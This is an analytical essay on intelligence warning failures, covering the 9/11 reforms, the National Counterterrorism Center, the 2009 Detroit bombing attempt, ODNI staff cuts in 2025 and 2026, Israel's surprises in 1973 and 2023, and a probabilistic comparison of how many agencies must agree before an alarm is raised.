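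Paul Pillar, a former deputy chief of the Counterterrorist Center, disputes the 9/11 Commission's account. He argues that intelligence officers had given leaders a good strategic picture of the terrorist threat, and that the more important failures were policy choices, which no reorganization of intelligence would correct. Pillar helped direct the work he is defending. Months before the attacks, he warned against redefining counterterrorism around catastrophic terrorism, and the Commission quotes that passage to show how officials underestimated the danger.

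Still, much of the Commission's own evidence supports him. The CIA told Bush that the only long-term solution was to end al-Qaeda's use of Afghanistan as a sanctuary. Neither Bush nor President Clinton seriously considered an invasion, and neither retaliated for the *Cole*. Both thought such measures out of proportion to the threat, and a better warning office would not have changed that. But Clarke conceded that even if his proposals had been adopted immediately in 2001, they would not have prevented the attacks.

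The hardest evidence for Zegart to explain comes from December 1999. The Jordanian police had arrested sixteen al-Qaeda terrorists, and a customs officer had caught Ressam bringing explosives across the border from Canada. For a few weeks the FBI shared information freely, and reports reached airport managers and local police who had never seen such material. The agencies had the same laws, cultures and structure as in 2001. The Commission attributes this openness to widespread worry about computer failures at the new year and, at least as much, to the publicity about the arrests. Zegart could reply that a system that works only when everyone is already alarmed is badly organized, and the agencies did return to their old habits in January.

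Policy explains why al-Qaeda still had a sanctuary in 2001 much better than it explains why an urgent search for two known terrorists was labeled routine. The Commission doubted that watchlisting the two men would have been enough to prevent the attacks, because neither was a pilot and al-Qaeda had replaced other operatives who could not enter the country. But the FBI could have held both on immigration charges or as witnesses in the *Cole* case, and the Commission thought that detaining them in late August might have derailed the plot.

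## The Director of National Intelligence and the National Counterterrorism Center since 2004

In December 2004 Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, the largest change to American intelligence since 1947. The Act created a Director of National Intelligence to lead all the agencies. It also gave a legal charter to the National Counterterrorism Center, whose analysts were to combine what the agencies knew about terrorism. The 9/11 Commission had proposed both changes in July. Five years later a man carried a bomb onto an airliner bound for Detroit, although analysts at the Center and the CIA had access to information that might have helped them stop him.

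### How Congress came to pass the Act

Before 2004 the director of central intelligence ran the CIA, advised the President and led the other agencies. Review panels had been saying since 1948 that this was too much for one person. Hayden, McConnell and colleagues (2024), in *Leadership Reflections on the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004*, agree that running the CIA and briefing the President was already more than a full-time job. They add that directors rarely used their limited powers over the other agencies. The 9/11 Commission wanted a separate director to lead the agencies and have more control over their budgets and staff.

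Reviewers had made similar criticisms in the 1990s, with little result. In 2004 the victims' families were lobbying hard, the Commission had held its inquiry in public, and evidence was mounting that the agencies had been wrong about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. Congress passed the Act before another commission, which President Bush had appointed to study the Iraq mistake, had finished its work. That commission blamed analysts who held on to old assumptions about Iraq and played down evidence that contradicted those assumptions. Some of the pressure for the Act came from a failure that pooling evidence would probably not have prevented.

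The National Counterterrorism Center was the third attempt in two years to integrate information about terrorist threats. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC)*, Congress gave that job to the new Department of Homeland Security in November 2002. Two months later Bush announced a Terrorist Threat Integration Center to do much the same thing, and it opened in May 2003 without a law establishing it. Michael Leiter, who directed the NCTC from 2007 to 2011, writes in *IRTPA and Counterterrorism* (2024) that the threat center was inside the CIA, that many people saw it as a CIA institution, and that it competed with the CIA's own Counterterrorist Center for relevance. Bush replaced it with the NCTC by executive order in August 2004. Congress then put the NCTC into law, partly because some members wanted a say in who ran it.

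### What the Director can and cannot order

The Act gave the Director of National Intelligence two of the three jobs the Director of Central Intelligence had held, advising the President and leading the intelligence agencies. The third job, running the CIA, went to a separate director, who reports through the Director of National Intelligence.

The director can "develop and determine" the main intelligence budget, while his predecessors could only "facilitate the development" of it. But the Defense Department's intelligence agencies get much of their money from other budgets, which he only discusses with the secretary of defense. He can also move staff between agencies for up to two years, after working out procedures with the heads of their departments.

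Section 1018 limits these powers by requiring the President to ensure that the Director "respects and does not abrogate" (cancel or override) the legal responsibilities of other departments. For example, the Director might want to move twenty linguists from the National Security Agency to the Counterterrorism Center. The agency belongs to the Defense Department, so the Secretary of Defense can object that the transfer interferes with the department's responsibilities. The linguists then stay where they are until the two agree or the President steps in.

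Congress had protected the departments in nearly the same way in 1947, and Zegart's explanation of that law also fits the 2004 act. Hayden and colleagues call section 1018 a muddled but perhaps masterful compromise. They say the Director fully controls only his own staff. When they wrote, that staff numbered about 1,750, less than 1 per cent of the intelligence agencies' government workforce.

The Director's influence therefore depends largely on the President. When Mike McConnell, the second Director, suggested that he didn't need to attend every morning intelligence briefing, Bush disagreed, saying the agencies would respond to a Director they saw constantly in the Oval Office. This arrangement works well under a president who wants a strong Director, but a president who dislikes the office can weaken it without changing the law.

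### What the Center does

The Center's staff can use more than 30 agency networks from one building. In 2011 the Congressional Research Service reported that, by all available accounts, the staff had access to every intelligence agency's databases, though it was unclear whether an analyst could search them all at once. The Center had more than 500 people, about 60 per cent of them on loan from other agencies. The Act gives its analysts "primary responsibility" in the government for analyzing terrorism, except purely domestic terrorism.

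The staff also keep a classified database of known and suspected terrorists. Before September 11, at least one part of the government's watchlist was a set of index cards. The Center's database now feeds an unclassified list at the FBI, which consular officers, border inspectors and local police can check. Such a system would have made it much easier to act on Mihdhar's name in 2000, but only if somebody had added it.

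Leiter says the Center saw more intelligence than any other agency but had trouble getting some CIA operational reports and FBI case files. He thinks the agencies had excellent security reasons for protecting some of this material and no good reason for protecting the rest.

The Center's other job is to plan. Its staff can set objectives for counterterrorism and divide the tasks among agencies, but they cannot direct operations. In August 2001 such a center might have made the FBI responsible for finding Mihdhar, but it could not have ordered the New York office to treat the search as urgent. The Center's June 2006 plan listed more than 500 tasks. Leiter admits that many people could not tell how much this early planning changed what agencies did and how much it listed what they were already doing. He thinks later plans were more useful, partly because some showed that an agency was spending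 far less on counterterrorism than its leaders' speeches implied.

The head of the Center reports to the Director on intelligence and to the President on planning. He could in theory recommend a policy to the President that the Director opposed, but in practice he works through the National Security Council's staff.

Colonel Brian Reinwald, then a student at the Army War College, complained in 2007 that the Center avoided conflict with other agencies and presented itself as a "non-confrontational think tank". He thought staff on loan stayed loyal to the agencies they would return to, and he wanted one body that could compel the others to act. His criticism of the loans is plausible, but Congress had deliberately withheld the power to compel, so the Center's managers could not be as bold as he wanted.

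### The Detroit airliner, December 25, 2009

On Christmas Day 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a Nigerian trained by al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen, tried to bomb Northwest Flight 253 as it approached Detroit from Amsterdam with 289 passengers aboard, but his bomb failed.

That November Abdulmutallab's father had told the American embassy in Nigeria that he feared his son had come under the influence of extremists. The Center's database contained Abdulmutallab's name, but he was not on the no-fly list. The agencies also had fragments of intelligence about the Yemeni branch's plans.

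The White House reviewed the case within two weeks and concluded that the agencies had shared information well enough. Analysts at both the CIA and the Center could have put the evidence together. But watchlist staff at both did not search all the available databases for more about Abdulmutallab, and the searches that staff did run on his name appear to have been incomplete or faulty. A finished intelligence report went out late, and nobody had a process for tracking whether a report had led to action. President Obama said the government had failed "to integrate and understand the intelligence that we already had".

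In its own findings, published in May 2010, the Senate Intelligence Committee said that no agency "saw itself as being responsible for tracking and identifying all terrorism threats", a passage that the Congressional Research Service quotes. Congress had given the Center primary responsibility for analyzing terrorism more than five years earlier. Two Republican members of the committee, Saxby Chambliss and Richard Burr, explained that the Center's staff had told investigators they mainly wrote strategic assessments and supported senior policymakers. Nobody there had the job of following every threat thoroughly or looking for more intelligence about a particular one.

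An analyst can fulfil a duty to analyze terrorism by writing an excellent paper on al-Qaeda in Yemen, without pursuing leads such as the young man whose father went to the embassy. The committee found that the Center's analysts, like those elsewhere, were concentrating on threats in Yemen. When two offices can see the same file, each can also reasonably assume that the other is working on it. Wider access to the cables about Mihdhar and Hazmi in 2000 would have helped the FBI agents who never saw them, but it would not have made any of the cables' many readers responsible for acting.

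Leiter was in charge at the time, and his account partly supports this. He says rivalry with the CIA's center led too many people to work on prominent tasks, such as tracking al-Qaeda's leaders and writing for the President's Daily Brief, while too few did the mundane work that probably mattered more. He also blames fragmentary intelligence, old State Department computer systems, and political pressure not to bar everyone in the database from traveling to the United States. The last point deserves some sympathy, because barring people on thin evidence would strand many innocent travelers. But that pressure doesn't explain why nobody searched for better evidence, since searching would have inconvenienced no one.

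The White House review may have judged information sharing too generously. If an analyst has to guess that a report exists and then search for it on the right network under the right spelling, the report is available only in a formal sense. Some of what the reviewers called poor analysis may have been a failure to pool information. Better software would help with that, but somebody would still have to decide that Abdulmutallab was worth a few hours' work. In 2010 the Center set up a Pursuit Group to follow up small leads that might point to an attack, the first time specific people had been assigned that job.

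The Center could also miss a threat because another agency had not shared its records. On November 5, 2009, seven weeks before the airliner case, Major Nidal Hasan killed 13 people at Fort Hood, an Army base in Texas. According to press reports, he had been in contact with a known terrorist in Yemen, but two years later it was still not publicly known whether the Center had seen this information. Much of the other relevant information was in the Army's internal records, which the Army would not necessarily have shared with the Center.

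### How much safer the reforms made the country

Leiter concludes that Americans are "markedly safer" from terrorism because of the Act. Hayden and colleagues, who include the first two Directors, credit the agencies with disrupting numerous plots but say the Act gave the Director broad responsibilities and often vague powers. All of these men helped run the institutions they are judging.

Leiter's most persuasive evidence is a small example, the briefing on current threats that he held every Friday. It grew until some 80 officers were squeezing into a conference room. An FBI analyst might mention that the Bureau could have something on a suspect, or a specialist in satellite imagery might know of a way to collect more. He says that almost every week somebody contributed an insight the group would otherwise have missed. The briefings gave people a regular occasion to volunteer what they knew,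 which the CIA analyst at the New York meeting of June 2001 had not done. Leiter also cites the operation that killed bin Laden in 2011, but that was a search for the most wanted man in the world, so it shows little about whether the agencies would notice someone unknown.

The absence of another attack on the scale of September 11, which defenders of the reforms can also cite, is weak evidence by itself because such attacks were already rare. Suppose that without the reforms they would happen at random, once every 30 years on average. The chance of going 22 years without one would be e^(−22/30), or about 48 per cent. If the reforms halved the rate, the chance would be e^(−22/60), or about 69 per cent. Someone who began with even odds on whether the reforms had halved the rate or done nothing should end up only about 59 per cent confident that they had halved it. Twenty-two years without an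 attack would be stronger evidence if one had been likely every five years, but nobody can work out the rate from a single case.

Other changes may also help explain why there has been no other attack on the scale of 9/11. Before the Act passed, the United States had driven al-Qaeda out of its Afghan sanctuary, airlines had strengthened their cockpit doors, and Congress had relaxed the rules that separated intelligence from criminal investigations. Near misses are better evidence than the absence of an attack, because investigators can trace who did what. On Christmas Day 2009, the warning system failed to stop a bomber from boarding a plane, and the plane survived only because his bomb malfunctioned.

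### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

Critics had long complained that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) was one more layer of bureaucracy, and President Trump and many Republicans in Congress agreed. The office had about 2,000 employees when Trump's second term began in January 2025. That August, Tulsi Gabbard, his first Director of that term, announced a plan called ODNI 2.0. According to MeriTalk's *Acting DNI Pulte Says ODNI Completes 4th Round of Layoffs*, the plan aimed to cut the office by nearly half by the end of September. Gokmen (2026), in *Trump administration removes over 50 staff from top US intelligence agency*, cites a CBS report that the target was a staff of about 1,300, a cut of about 35 per cent.

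Gabbard also scaled back three smaller centers, which dealt with foreign influence operations, cyber threats, and weapons proliferation and biosecurity. She planned to move their core functions into the National Intelligence Council and another part of the office.

Gabbard left in June 2026, and Trump temporarily replaced her with Bill Pulte, a mortgage regulator with no experience in national security. Trump had called the office "unnecessary and or too big", according to Lynch in *Trump official quietly begging employees back after brutal firings*. Within days Pulte dismissed six political appointees and returned 45 officials on loan from other agencies. The office lost about 200 people between the beginning of June and late July, when it was little more than half its early 2025 size, according to The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1*.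 On July 28 Pulte claimed a 30 per cent reduction and announced a fifth and "near final" round of dismissals. DiMolfetta (2026) notes in *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote* that Pulte did not disclose how many people this round affected.

The Counterterrorism Center appears to have escaped most of the cuts. Lyn (2026), in *Trump administration conducting mass firings at top US intelligence agency*, repeated an early NBC report that Pulte had ordered staff to pick 400 of the Center's people for dismissal. But a source told Lillis, Cohen and Holmes (2026), in *Trump’s acting chief of national intelligence fires 6 political appointees*, that the first cuts had not touched the Center. Officials still said in July that it had not been significantly affected.

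The National Intelligence Council fared much worse. Its officers produce joint assessments that give all the agencies' views of a danger. About 20 people left or lost their posts, including the senior officers for Russia, China and Europe, and Pulte's office put the council's top official on leave. The CIA had already stopped co-writing the council's assessments in 2025, according to officials quoted in *‘Little lily pads’*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times. Five current and former officials said none of the assessments had focused on the war with Iran. The CIA says it "participates fully", and the Director's office says output is close to its historical level. Neither side has published figures. If the officials are right, strategic warning has suffered more than tactical warning, since the Center still follows terrorist threats daily.

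Jay Clayton became Director in August 2026 and has reversed some of this. He wants to return to traditional work such as coordinating the agencies, according to New York Times reporting cited in the Daily Beast's *Secret Chaos Inside Trump’s Spy Agency Exposed*. NBC, quoted in Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026), reports that by November he was asking some former staff to come back, mostly people on loan whom his predecessors had sent home. At his confirmation hearing, he would not promise to restore the three smaller centers.

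Congress has debated larger changes. Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, proposed capping the office at 650 full-time employees. His committee's July bill, the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), would have reformed the National Intelligence Council, renamed the Counterterrorism Center and moved a separate counterintelligence center to the FBI. The law Congress enacted in December calls for a staffing plan for the Director's office, but none of its headings on the office mention moving the Counterterrorism Center.

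The Senate Intelligence Committee approved its next bill in May 2026. According to the committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the bill would limit the Center's domestic work and abolish two councils that help the Director coordinate the agencies. Congress does not appear to have passed the bill by mid-November. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that Congress had little time left and had not finished the annual defense bill, and that Democrats were about to take control of both chambers.

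At the end of 2026, the Director's office and the Center both still exist, and the Center has not moved. Unlike the warning officer's post that Clapper abolished, both are established by an act of Congress, but two Directors were still able to cut nearly half the office's staff in eighteen months.

### Whether either body owns a warning

The Center comes closer than the Director. It has better access to evidence about terrorism than any earlier American office had, but it still depends on the goodwill of the agencies that hold the evidence. Two former officials told Reuters that the FBI stopped sharing some intelligence with the Center for several weeks in late 2025. The Center's head at the time, Joe Kent, and his staff had tried to investigate the shooting of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, and FBI leaders thought the Center was exceeding its authority. They may have been right,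 since the Act keeps the Center out of purely domestic cases. But if the FBI can settle such a dispute by withholding intelligence, the Center does not fully pass the test of access.

The Center is clearly responsible for international terrorism, but its responsibility ends at an awkward boundary with domestic terrorism. Leiter argues that the internet has blurred the line between the two, and he wants the Center to help with both. The Senate bill would instead move the Center away from domestic terrorism. There are good civil liberties reasons for keeping intelligence agencies out of domestic politics, but doing so could again mean that neither the Center nor the FBI takes responsibility for an attacker who doesn't fit either category.

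The National Counterterrorism Center has an adequate voice, because its analysts write for the President's Daily Brief and its head can take plans to the President. Accountability has also improved since 2001. Investigators established the main errors behind the attempted airliner bombing of Christmas 2009 within five months. Provisions that became law in December 2025 require the FBI to tell Congress within 30 days of making a material change to the rules for the terrorist watchlist (Senate Intelligence Committee, 2025).

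The Director has the stronger voice. In October 2026 Clayton sent Secretary of State Marco Rubio an unclassified memo warning that Iranian plots to kill Americans had reached "advanced stages" in the Middle East and elsewhere. CBS News' *Iran has "increased efforts to target U.S. personnel," intel chief warns* reports that Clayton named no targets but said the agencies were working to make secret intelligence available to more of Rubio's staff. But the Director's warnings are useful only if analysts are willing to give him bad news. Two former officials and a current one told Reuters that some analysts now avoid writing assessments that contradict the White House, for fear of retaliation.

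The Director does worse on the other tests. The Director leads eighteen agencies, but when the CIA stopped writing for the National Intelligence Council, Gabbard evidently could not make it resume. Warning also competes with the Director's other duties. Clayton chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Force on AI and, according to MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation*, is also acting national cyber director, so the Director once again has three jobs. Congress needs information to hold the Director to account, but Gabbard's office, whose team had accused lawmakers of leaking, briefly stopped sending them intelligence reports after the American strikes on Iran in June 2025, and again after American forces captured Venezuela's president in January 2026.

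The Senate's 2027 bill would also require the Director and the Pentagon's intelligence chief to set up a task force to coordinate indications and warning of a Chinese attack on Taiwan. Half a century after the Watch Committee closed, the senators evidently think the Director needs a dedicated warning group for at least one danger.

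## One warning agency or several: Israel after 1973 and the arithmetic of redundancy

After Pearl Harbor, and again after September 11, Americans decided that their intelligence was too scattered and tried to bring it together. Israelis drew the opposite lesson after Egypt and Syria launched a surprise attack on October 6, 1973, which was Yom Kippur, the Jewish Day of Atonement. The day before, the only Israeli office that produced national intelligence assessments had called war improbable. An official inquiry recommended setting up other offices to challenge it. On October 7, 2023, Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist movement that ruled Gaza, surprised Israel again, although two agencies were by then assessing Gaza.

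### A single estimate in 1973

The government appointed a commission under Shimon Agranat, the president of Israel's Supreme Court. In its interim report, the Agranat Commission (1974) put most of the blame on the director of military intelligence, Major General Eli Zeira, and the head of his research department. That department was "the only body in the country engaged in intelligence research", so the chief of staff, the prime minister and the cabinet all relied on the same assessment.

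Its analysts held to what Israelis called "the conception", the belief that Egypt would not go to war until it had the air power to strike deep inside Israel and paralyze the Israeli air force, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. When both armies massed on the front lines in unprecedented numbers, the analysts explained the Egyptian troops as an exercise and the Syrian ones as a defensive deployment. At about 4:30 on the morning of the attack, Zeira received new information and told the army that war would start at six that evening, but it started at about two in the afternoon.

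Zeira had also promised the army enough notice of any full-scale attack to call up its reserves in good order. The commission found no grounds for this promise. The army had trusted it so completely that it had no detailed plan for holding both fronts with regular troops alone.

Israel's leaders did question the estimate. The political scientist Janice Gross Stein recounts in *Bringing Politics Back In* (2024) that Prime Minister Golda Meir and Defense Minister Moshe Dayan repeatedly asked in the last days before the war why intelligence officers were so confident. But they had no rival assessment to compare with the answers. They also had reason to feel reassured, because military intelligence had a special means of listening to senior officials in Cairo. Israel kept this source secret for almost forty years, but Meir had known since 1972 that it was supposed to give definitive warning.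 The Agranat Commission criticized Zeira for failing to use additional measures at his disposal, probably a reference to this source. If so, Meir was reassured by the lack of warning from a source that Zeira had not switched on.

### What became of the Agranat reforms

According to The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Whatever Happened to Alternative Views in Intelligence Analysis?*, the argument in Jerusalem after the war was that an overbearing directorate had drowned out the skeptics. *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning?* (Jonathan Roll, Hoover Institution, 2025) summarizes the Agranat Commission's four recommendations about assessment. The prime minister should have an intelligence adviser from outside the military. The Foreign Ministry's research unit should be strengthened and take over political analysis. Military intelligence should research only military matters, and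 the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, should have its own analysis unit.

Yigael Yadin, a member of the commission, had already helped write a report with similar proposals in 1963, which the government had not acted on. According to The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Revisionist View of the Intelligence Failure of the Yom Kippur War*, he wanted the head of military intelligence to remain first among equals but also wanted leaders to hear second opinions.

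Most of the reforms did not take hold after 1974 either. Zvi Zamir, who headed the Mossad in 1973 and had given the government a correct warning before the war, blamed military intelligence for refusing to give up its position. He also blamed two senior ministers who did not want the changes to give Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin authority over intelligence. Zamir was defending his former service, but later inquiries support his complaint that little had changed. A parliamentary committee recommended in 2004 that the Mossad take over political intelligence, and another panel again proposed an intelligence staff for the prime minister.

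The reforms left Israel with more than one intelligence assessment. INSS, an Israeli research institute, notes that the prime minister and senior ministers began receiving regular assessments from the Mossad, military intelligence and Shin Bet, the domestic security service. It calls this a substantive advance on 1973, but describes pluralism as now "ostensibly" part of the system. Military intelligence and Shin Bet shared the work of analysing Gaza.

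Stein thinks the reforms Israel adopted had all atrophied by October 2023, while Roll describes a partial pluralism in which military intelligence still dominated. The difference matters because we could learn little from the 2023 attack about the value of having several agencies if only one had really judged the evidence. Military intelligence and Shin Bet both judged the danger from Gaza, though not as equals. Shin Bet had its own informants and interception, took part in the decisions on the night of the attack, and later admitted that it had largely failed to read the signals.

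Military intelligence also had a devil's advocate unit, created in the reforms after 1973 and nicknamed Ipcha Mistabra, Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is more likely." The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* describes a letter that the unit's head wrote two months after the attack. He recalled sending notes to decision-makers in the army and the government on September 21 and 26, 2023, arguing that Hamas would soon start a confrontation. One of his reasons was that Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations. He made the same case at two meetings that month.

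The officer was describing his own foresight after the event, but he gave dates and said his notes had circulated widely, details that others could check. By his account, he predicted a confrontation, which could have meant rockets, and he did not claim to have predicted a mass invasion. It was still a strategic warning from a unit responsible for giving one, but it had no effect.

A former deputy foreign minister, writing in The Jerusalem Post, gives several reasons why the unit had so little influence. It reported to the head of military intelligence, whose assessments it was supposed to challenge and who could affect its officers' promotions. It stayed small while Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, grew much larger. The unit had too few people to read raw intelligence, so it worked mainly from other analysts' reports and saw the evidence through their interpretation.

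### October 7, 2023

On October 7, 2023, several thousand Hamas fighters crossed the Gaza border in more than 100 places, killed nearly 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. Eighteen months earlier, in April 2022, Israel's Unit 8200 had obtained a Hamas plan for such an attack, known as "Jericho Wall". It called for a rocket barrage, drones to knock out Israeli cameras and remotely controlled guns, and gunmen on paragliders and motorcycles.

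Senior intelligence officers and the commanders responsible for Gaza heard about the plan and judged it beyond Hamas's abilities. Commanders claim they sent a report on it to the offices of the chief of staff, the defense minister and the prime minister, but Stein writes that it never arrived. Nobody briefed the army's head of operations on the plan either, according to Ynet's *IDF operations chief left in the dark on Hamas’ Oct. 7 plan*.

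Junior soldiers took the plan more seriously. In late September or early October 2023, a sergeant in Unit 8200 emailed the Gaza Division's intelligence officer and others to say that Hamas had rehearsed the plan. "It is no longer a plan only on paper", the sergeant wrote in the email, which the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research body, reproduces. Young women who watched the border for the army had seen Hamas build a replica of an Israeli observation post and practice hitting it with drones, but their superiors dismissed their reports.

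The army had meanwhile reduced its ability to notice an attack. Officers who believed Hamas was deterred had moved people and equipment to other subjects, leaving three junior staff in the department responsible for warning of an invasion. In May 2023 the intelligence officer of the Southern Command warned that Unit 8200 was collecting too little on Gaza, but nobody fixed the problem. Planners had allowed for a ground attack at up to eight points on the border, according to the German broadcaster DW, while Hamas had prepared more than 60 routes.

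During the night of October 6, officers received at least five warning signs, including the activation of dozens of Israeli SIM cards in Gaza. Ynet's *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* reports that the officers found a plausible explanation for each one, usually that something similar had happened before without an attack. This was reasonable for any single sign. They also did not know that one of Unit 8200's systems was down from 11 p.m. until 5 a.m., so the lack of further evidence may have reassured them even though that system could not have supplied any.

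Senior officers discussed the signs by telephone around midnight and again around 3 a.m., when the head of Shin Bet and an official from the prime minister's office joined them. Both times they agreed that Hamas was holding an exercise or, at worst, preparing a small raid to take hostages. They sent a special team to the border but no large reinforcements, and nobody woke Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu.

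Netanyahu had received more general warnings that year. In March and July, the head of research in military intelligence wrote to him that the public conflict over his plan to weaken the courts was encouraging Israel's enemies to attack. In July the head of Shin Bet told him that war was coming. Stein argues that Netanyahu discounted these warnings because acting on them would have endangered his coalition. He and his allies also did not want to question the belief that Hamas was deterred, because a quiet Gaza let them concentrate on the West Bank. In his published answers to Israel's state comptroller, the government's auditor, Netanyahu replies that the services had determined "unequivocally" that Hamas was deterred (as worded in Ynet's *Netanyahu denies responsibility for October 7 failures*). He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the agencies do seem to have believed that war was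 becoming more likely and that Hamas did not want one.

In its 2025 inquiry, the army admitted a "fundamental misunderstanding" of Hamas over many years (NPR, *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack*, 2025). A committee under a retired general, Sami Turgeman, then spent five months reviewing 25 internal investigations, according to Ynet. In November 2025 it concluded that various units had possessed "high-quality and exceptional intelligence" (TRT World, *Israel's army chief calls for 'systemic' probe into October 7 'failures'*). This is consistent with the cuts in collection, because the army knew how Hamas planned to attack but lacked good evidence of when.

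Investigators have not yet examined how the agencies worked together, and the chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, called for an inquiry into exactly that. The comptroller has published almost 50 reports on the war and the failures before it. A High Court decision froze eight others, four of which deal with the core of the failure, as he explained in Arutz Sheva's *מבקר המדינה* (2026). On the third anniversary of the attack, Israel was still waiting for a state commission, according to Helm (2026), in *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?*

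### Three offices and three rules

Israel had one body assessing intelligence when it was surprised in 1973 and two when it was surprised in 2023. We can't determine the best number from these two cases, but a calculation with invented numbers can help separate the question of how many offices judge a danger from that of how many must agree before anyone issues a warning.

Suppose three offices each decide once a year whether an attack is coming. When an attack is coming, each office misses it 40 per cent of the time. When no attack is coming, each raises a false alarm 5 per cent of the time. Suppose also, for now, that their errors are independent, so a mistake by one office doesn't make a mistake by another more likely.

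If any one office may sound the alarm, a danger goes unannounced only when all three miss it, and the chance of that is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4 per cent. In a safe year, the chance that all three stay quiet is 0.95³, so the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3 per cent.

If two of the three agencies must agree to raise the alarm, it fails when two or three of them miss the danger. Exactly two can miss it in three ways, so the chance of failure is 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³, or 35.2 per cent. The chance of a false alarm, calculated the same way, is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or 0.7 per cent.

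If all three must agree, any one of them can block a true alarm. Together they catch 21.6 per cent of dangers (0.6³) and miss the other 78.4 per cent. Their false alarm rate is about 0.01 per cent (0.05³).

How far leaders should believe an alarm depends on how many offices must agree to raise it. Suppose the chance of an attack is 1 per cent a year, so that 100 of every 10,000 years contain a real danger. Over 10,000 years, the offices give about 94 true alarms and 1,412 false ones (9,900 × 0.1426) under the first rule, so an alarm is right about 6 per cent of the time. When two must agree, they give about 65 true alarms and 72 false ones, and when all must agree, about 22 true alarms and one false one.

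| Who can sound the alarm | Real dangers missed | False alarms in safe years | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One office working alone | 40% | 5% | 11% |
| Any one of three | 6.4% | 14.3% | 6% |
| Any two of three | 35.2% | 0.7% | 47% |
| All three together | 78.4% | 0.01% | 95% |

Requiring two of three agencies to agree before warning leads to fewer missed dangers and fewer false alarms than relying on a single agency. Letting any one of the three sound the alarm catches far more dangers, but leaders would receive about 14 false alarms a century.

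The political scientist Martin Landau made the classic case for this kind of duplication in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). Administrative reformers had long treated two agencies doing the same work as waste. Landau drew on engineering to argue against them. He had once been on a plane that landed safely after a rudder problem because the pilot could compensate with other parts of the aircraft. Engineers can make a system more reliable than any of its components by adding spare parts. Landau thought the same was true of government, and saw the separation of powers as useful duplication.

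In the example above, the chance of missing a danger falls from 40 per cent with one office to 16 per cent with two and 6.4 per cent with three. But unlike a spare rudder control, which does no harm when nobody needs it, each extra office can raise false alarms.

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz studied both errors in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), which compares two ways for fallible people to choose projects. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it. In a polyarchy, any of several people can approve it alone. Hierarchies reject more good projects and polyarchies accept more bad ones, so the better arrangement depends on how many good projects there are and how bad each mistake is. Applied to alarms, the first rule in the table is a polyarchy and the last is a hierarchy.

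In this example, letting any one office sound the alarm catches about 29 more dangers in 10,000 years than requiring two to agree, but it also produces about 1,340 more false alarms. If a timely warning prevents the whole loss, this is worthwhile when a missed attack does more than about 47 times as much harm as a false alarm. A missed invasion could easily do 47 times as much harm as needlessly sending a few battalions to the border, but perhaps not 47 times as much as needlessly calling up the whole reserve. It therefore seems sensible to let one office trigger small precautions and require a second to agree before large ones. Requiring all three to agree is rarely worthwhile, because it is better than requiring two only if a missed attack does less than about 1.6 times as much harm as a false alarm.

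Israel's army took such a precaution in September 2023. Some officers expected a limited attack around Yom Kippur, so the army sent extra infantry to the Gaza border. When no attack came, commanders became more confident that Hamas was deterred. Some of them believed Hamas had postponed an attack because it saw the troops. That may be true, but Stein finds no independent confirmation. Either way, commanders could have accepted the alert as a small burden of acting on an uncertain warning, but they took the absence of an attack as evidence that there was no danger.

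### When the offices make the same mistakes

These figures depend on the offices failing independently. In a common-cause failure, a shared source, assumption or superior makes supposedly separate bodies fail together.

Suppose that in 20 per cent of real dangers all three offices miss the threat because they share a false belief. In the rest, each misses a quarter independently. Each office still misses 40 per cent overall (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25), so anyone who tested them separately would notice no difference. But if any one office can issue a warning, the three together now miss 21.3 per cent (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25³), more than three times as many as before. A hundred offices with the same false belief would still miss 20 per cent. If shared beliefs caused three-quarters of each office's misses, three offices would miss 30 per cent, and most of the gain from having three would be lost.

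Offices can also share false alarms, for instance by trusting the same dishonest informant. If half of each office's false alarms are shared too, the table changes as follows.

| Who can sound the alarm | Real dangers missed | False alarms in safe years | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 21.3% | 9.8% | 8% |
| Any two of three | 32.5% | 2.7% | 20% |
| All three together | 66.3% | 2.5% | 12% |

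When offices tend to err together, the stricter rules miss slightly fewer dangers, because the offices are also more often right together. But when all three sound the alarm, they are right only 12 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for independent offices. That is hardly more often than one office alone. Leaders who hear that every agency agrees should therefore ask whether the agencies had separate reasons for agreeing. The American departments that all endorsed the June 1950 estimate on Korea shared one belief about Moscow, so their agreement added little.

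Israel's agencies had all three kinds of common cause in 2023. They all assumed that Hamas was deterred and could not mount a large attack. Military intelligence sources told The Jerusalem Post that the main failure was Israel's as a whole, because none of the army, Shin Bet or the politicians had considered a mass invasion. This account conveniently spreads the blame, but it matches what Roll and Stein found. The agencies were also exposed to the same deception, as Hamas leaders apparently staged conversations that they knew Israel would intercept. Finally, the devil's advocate had the same superior as the analysts he was meant to contradict.

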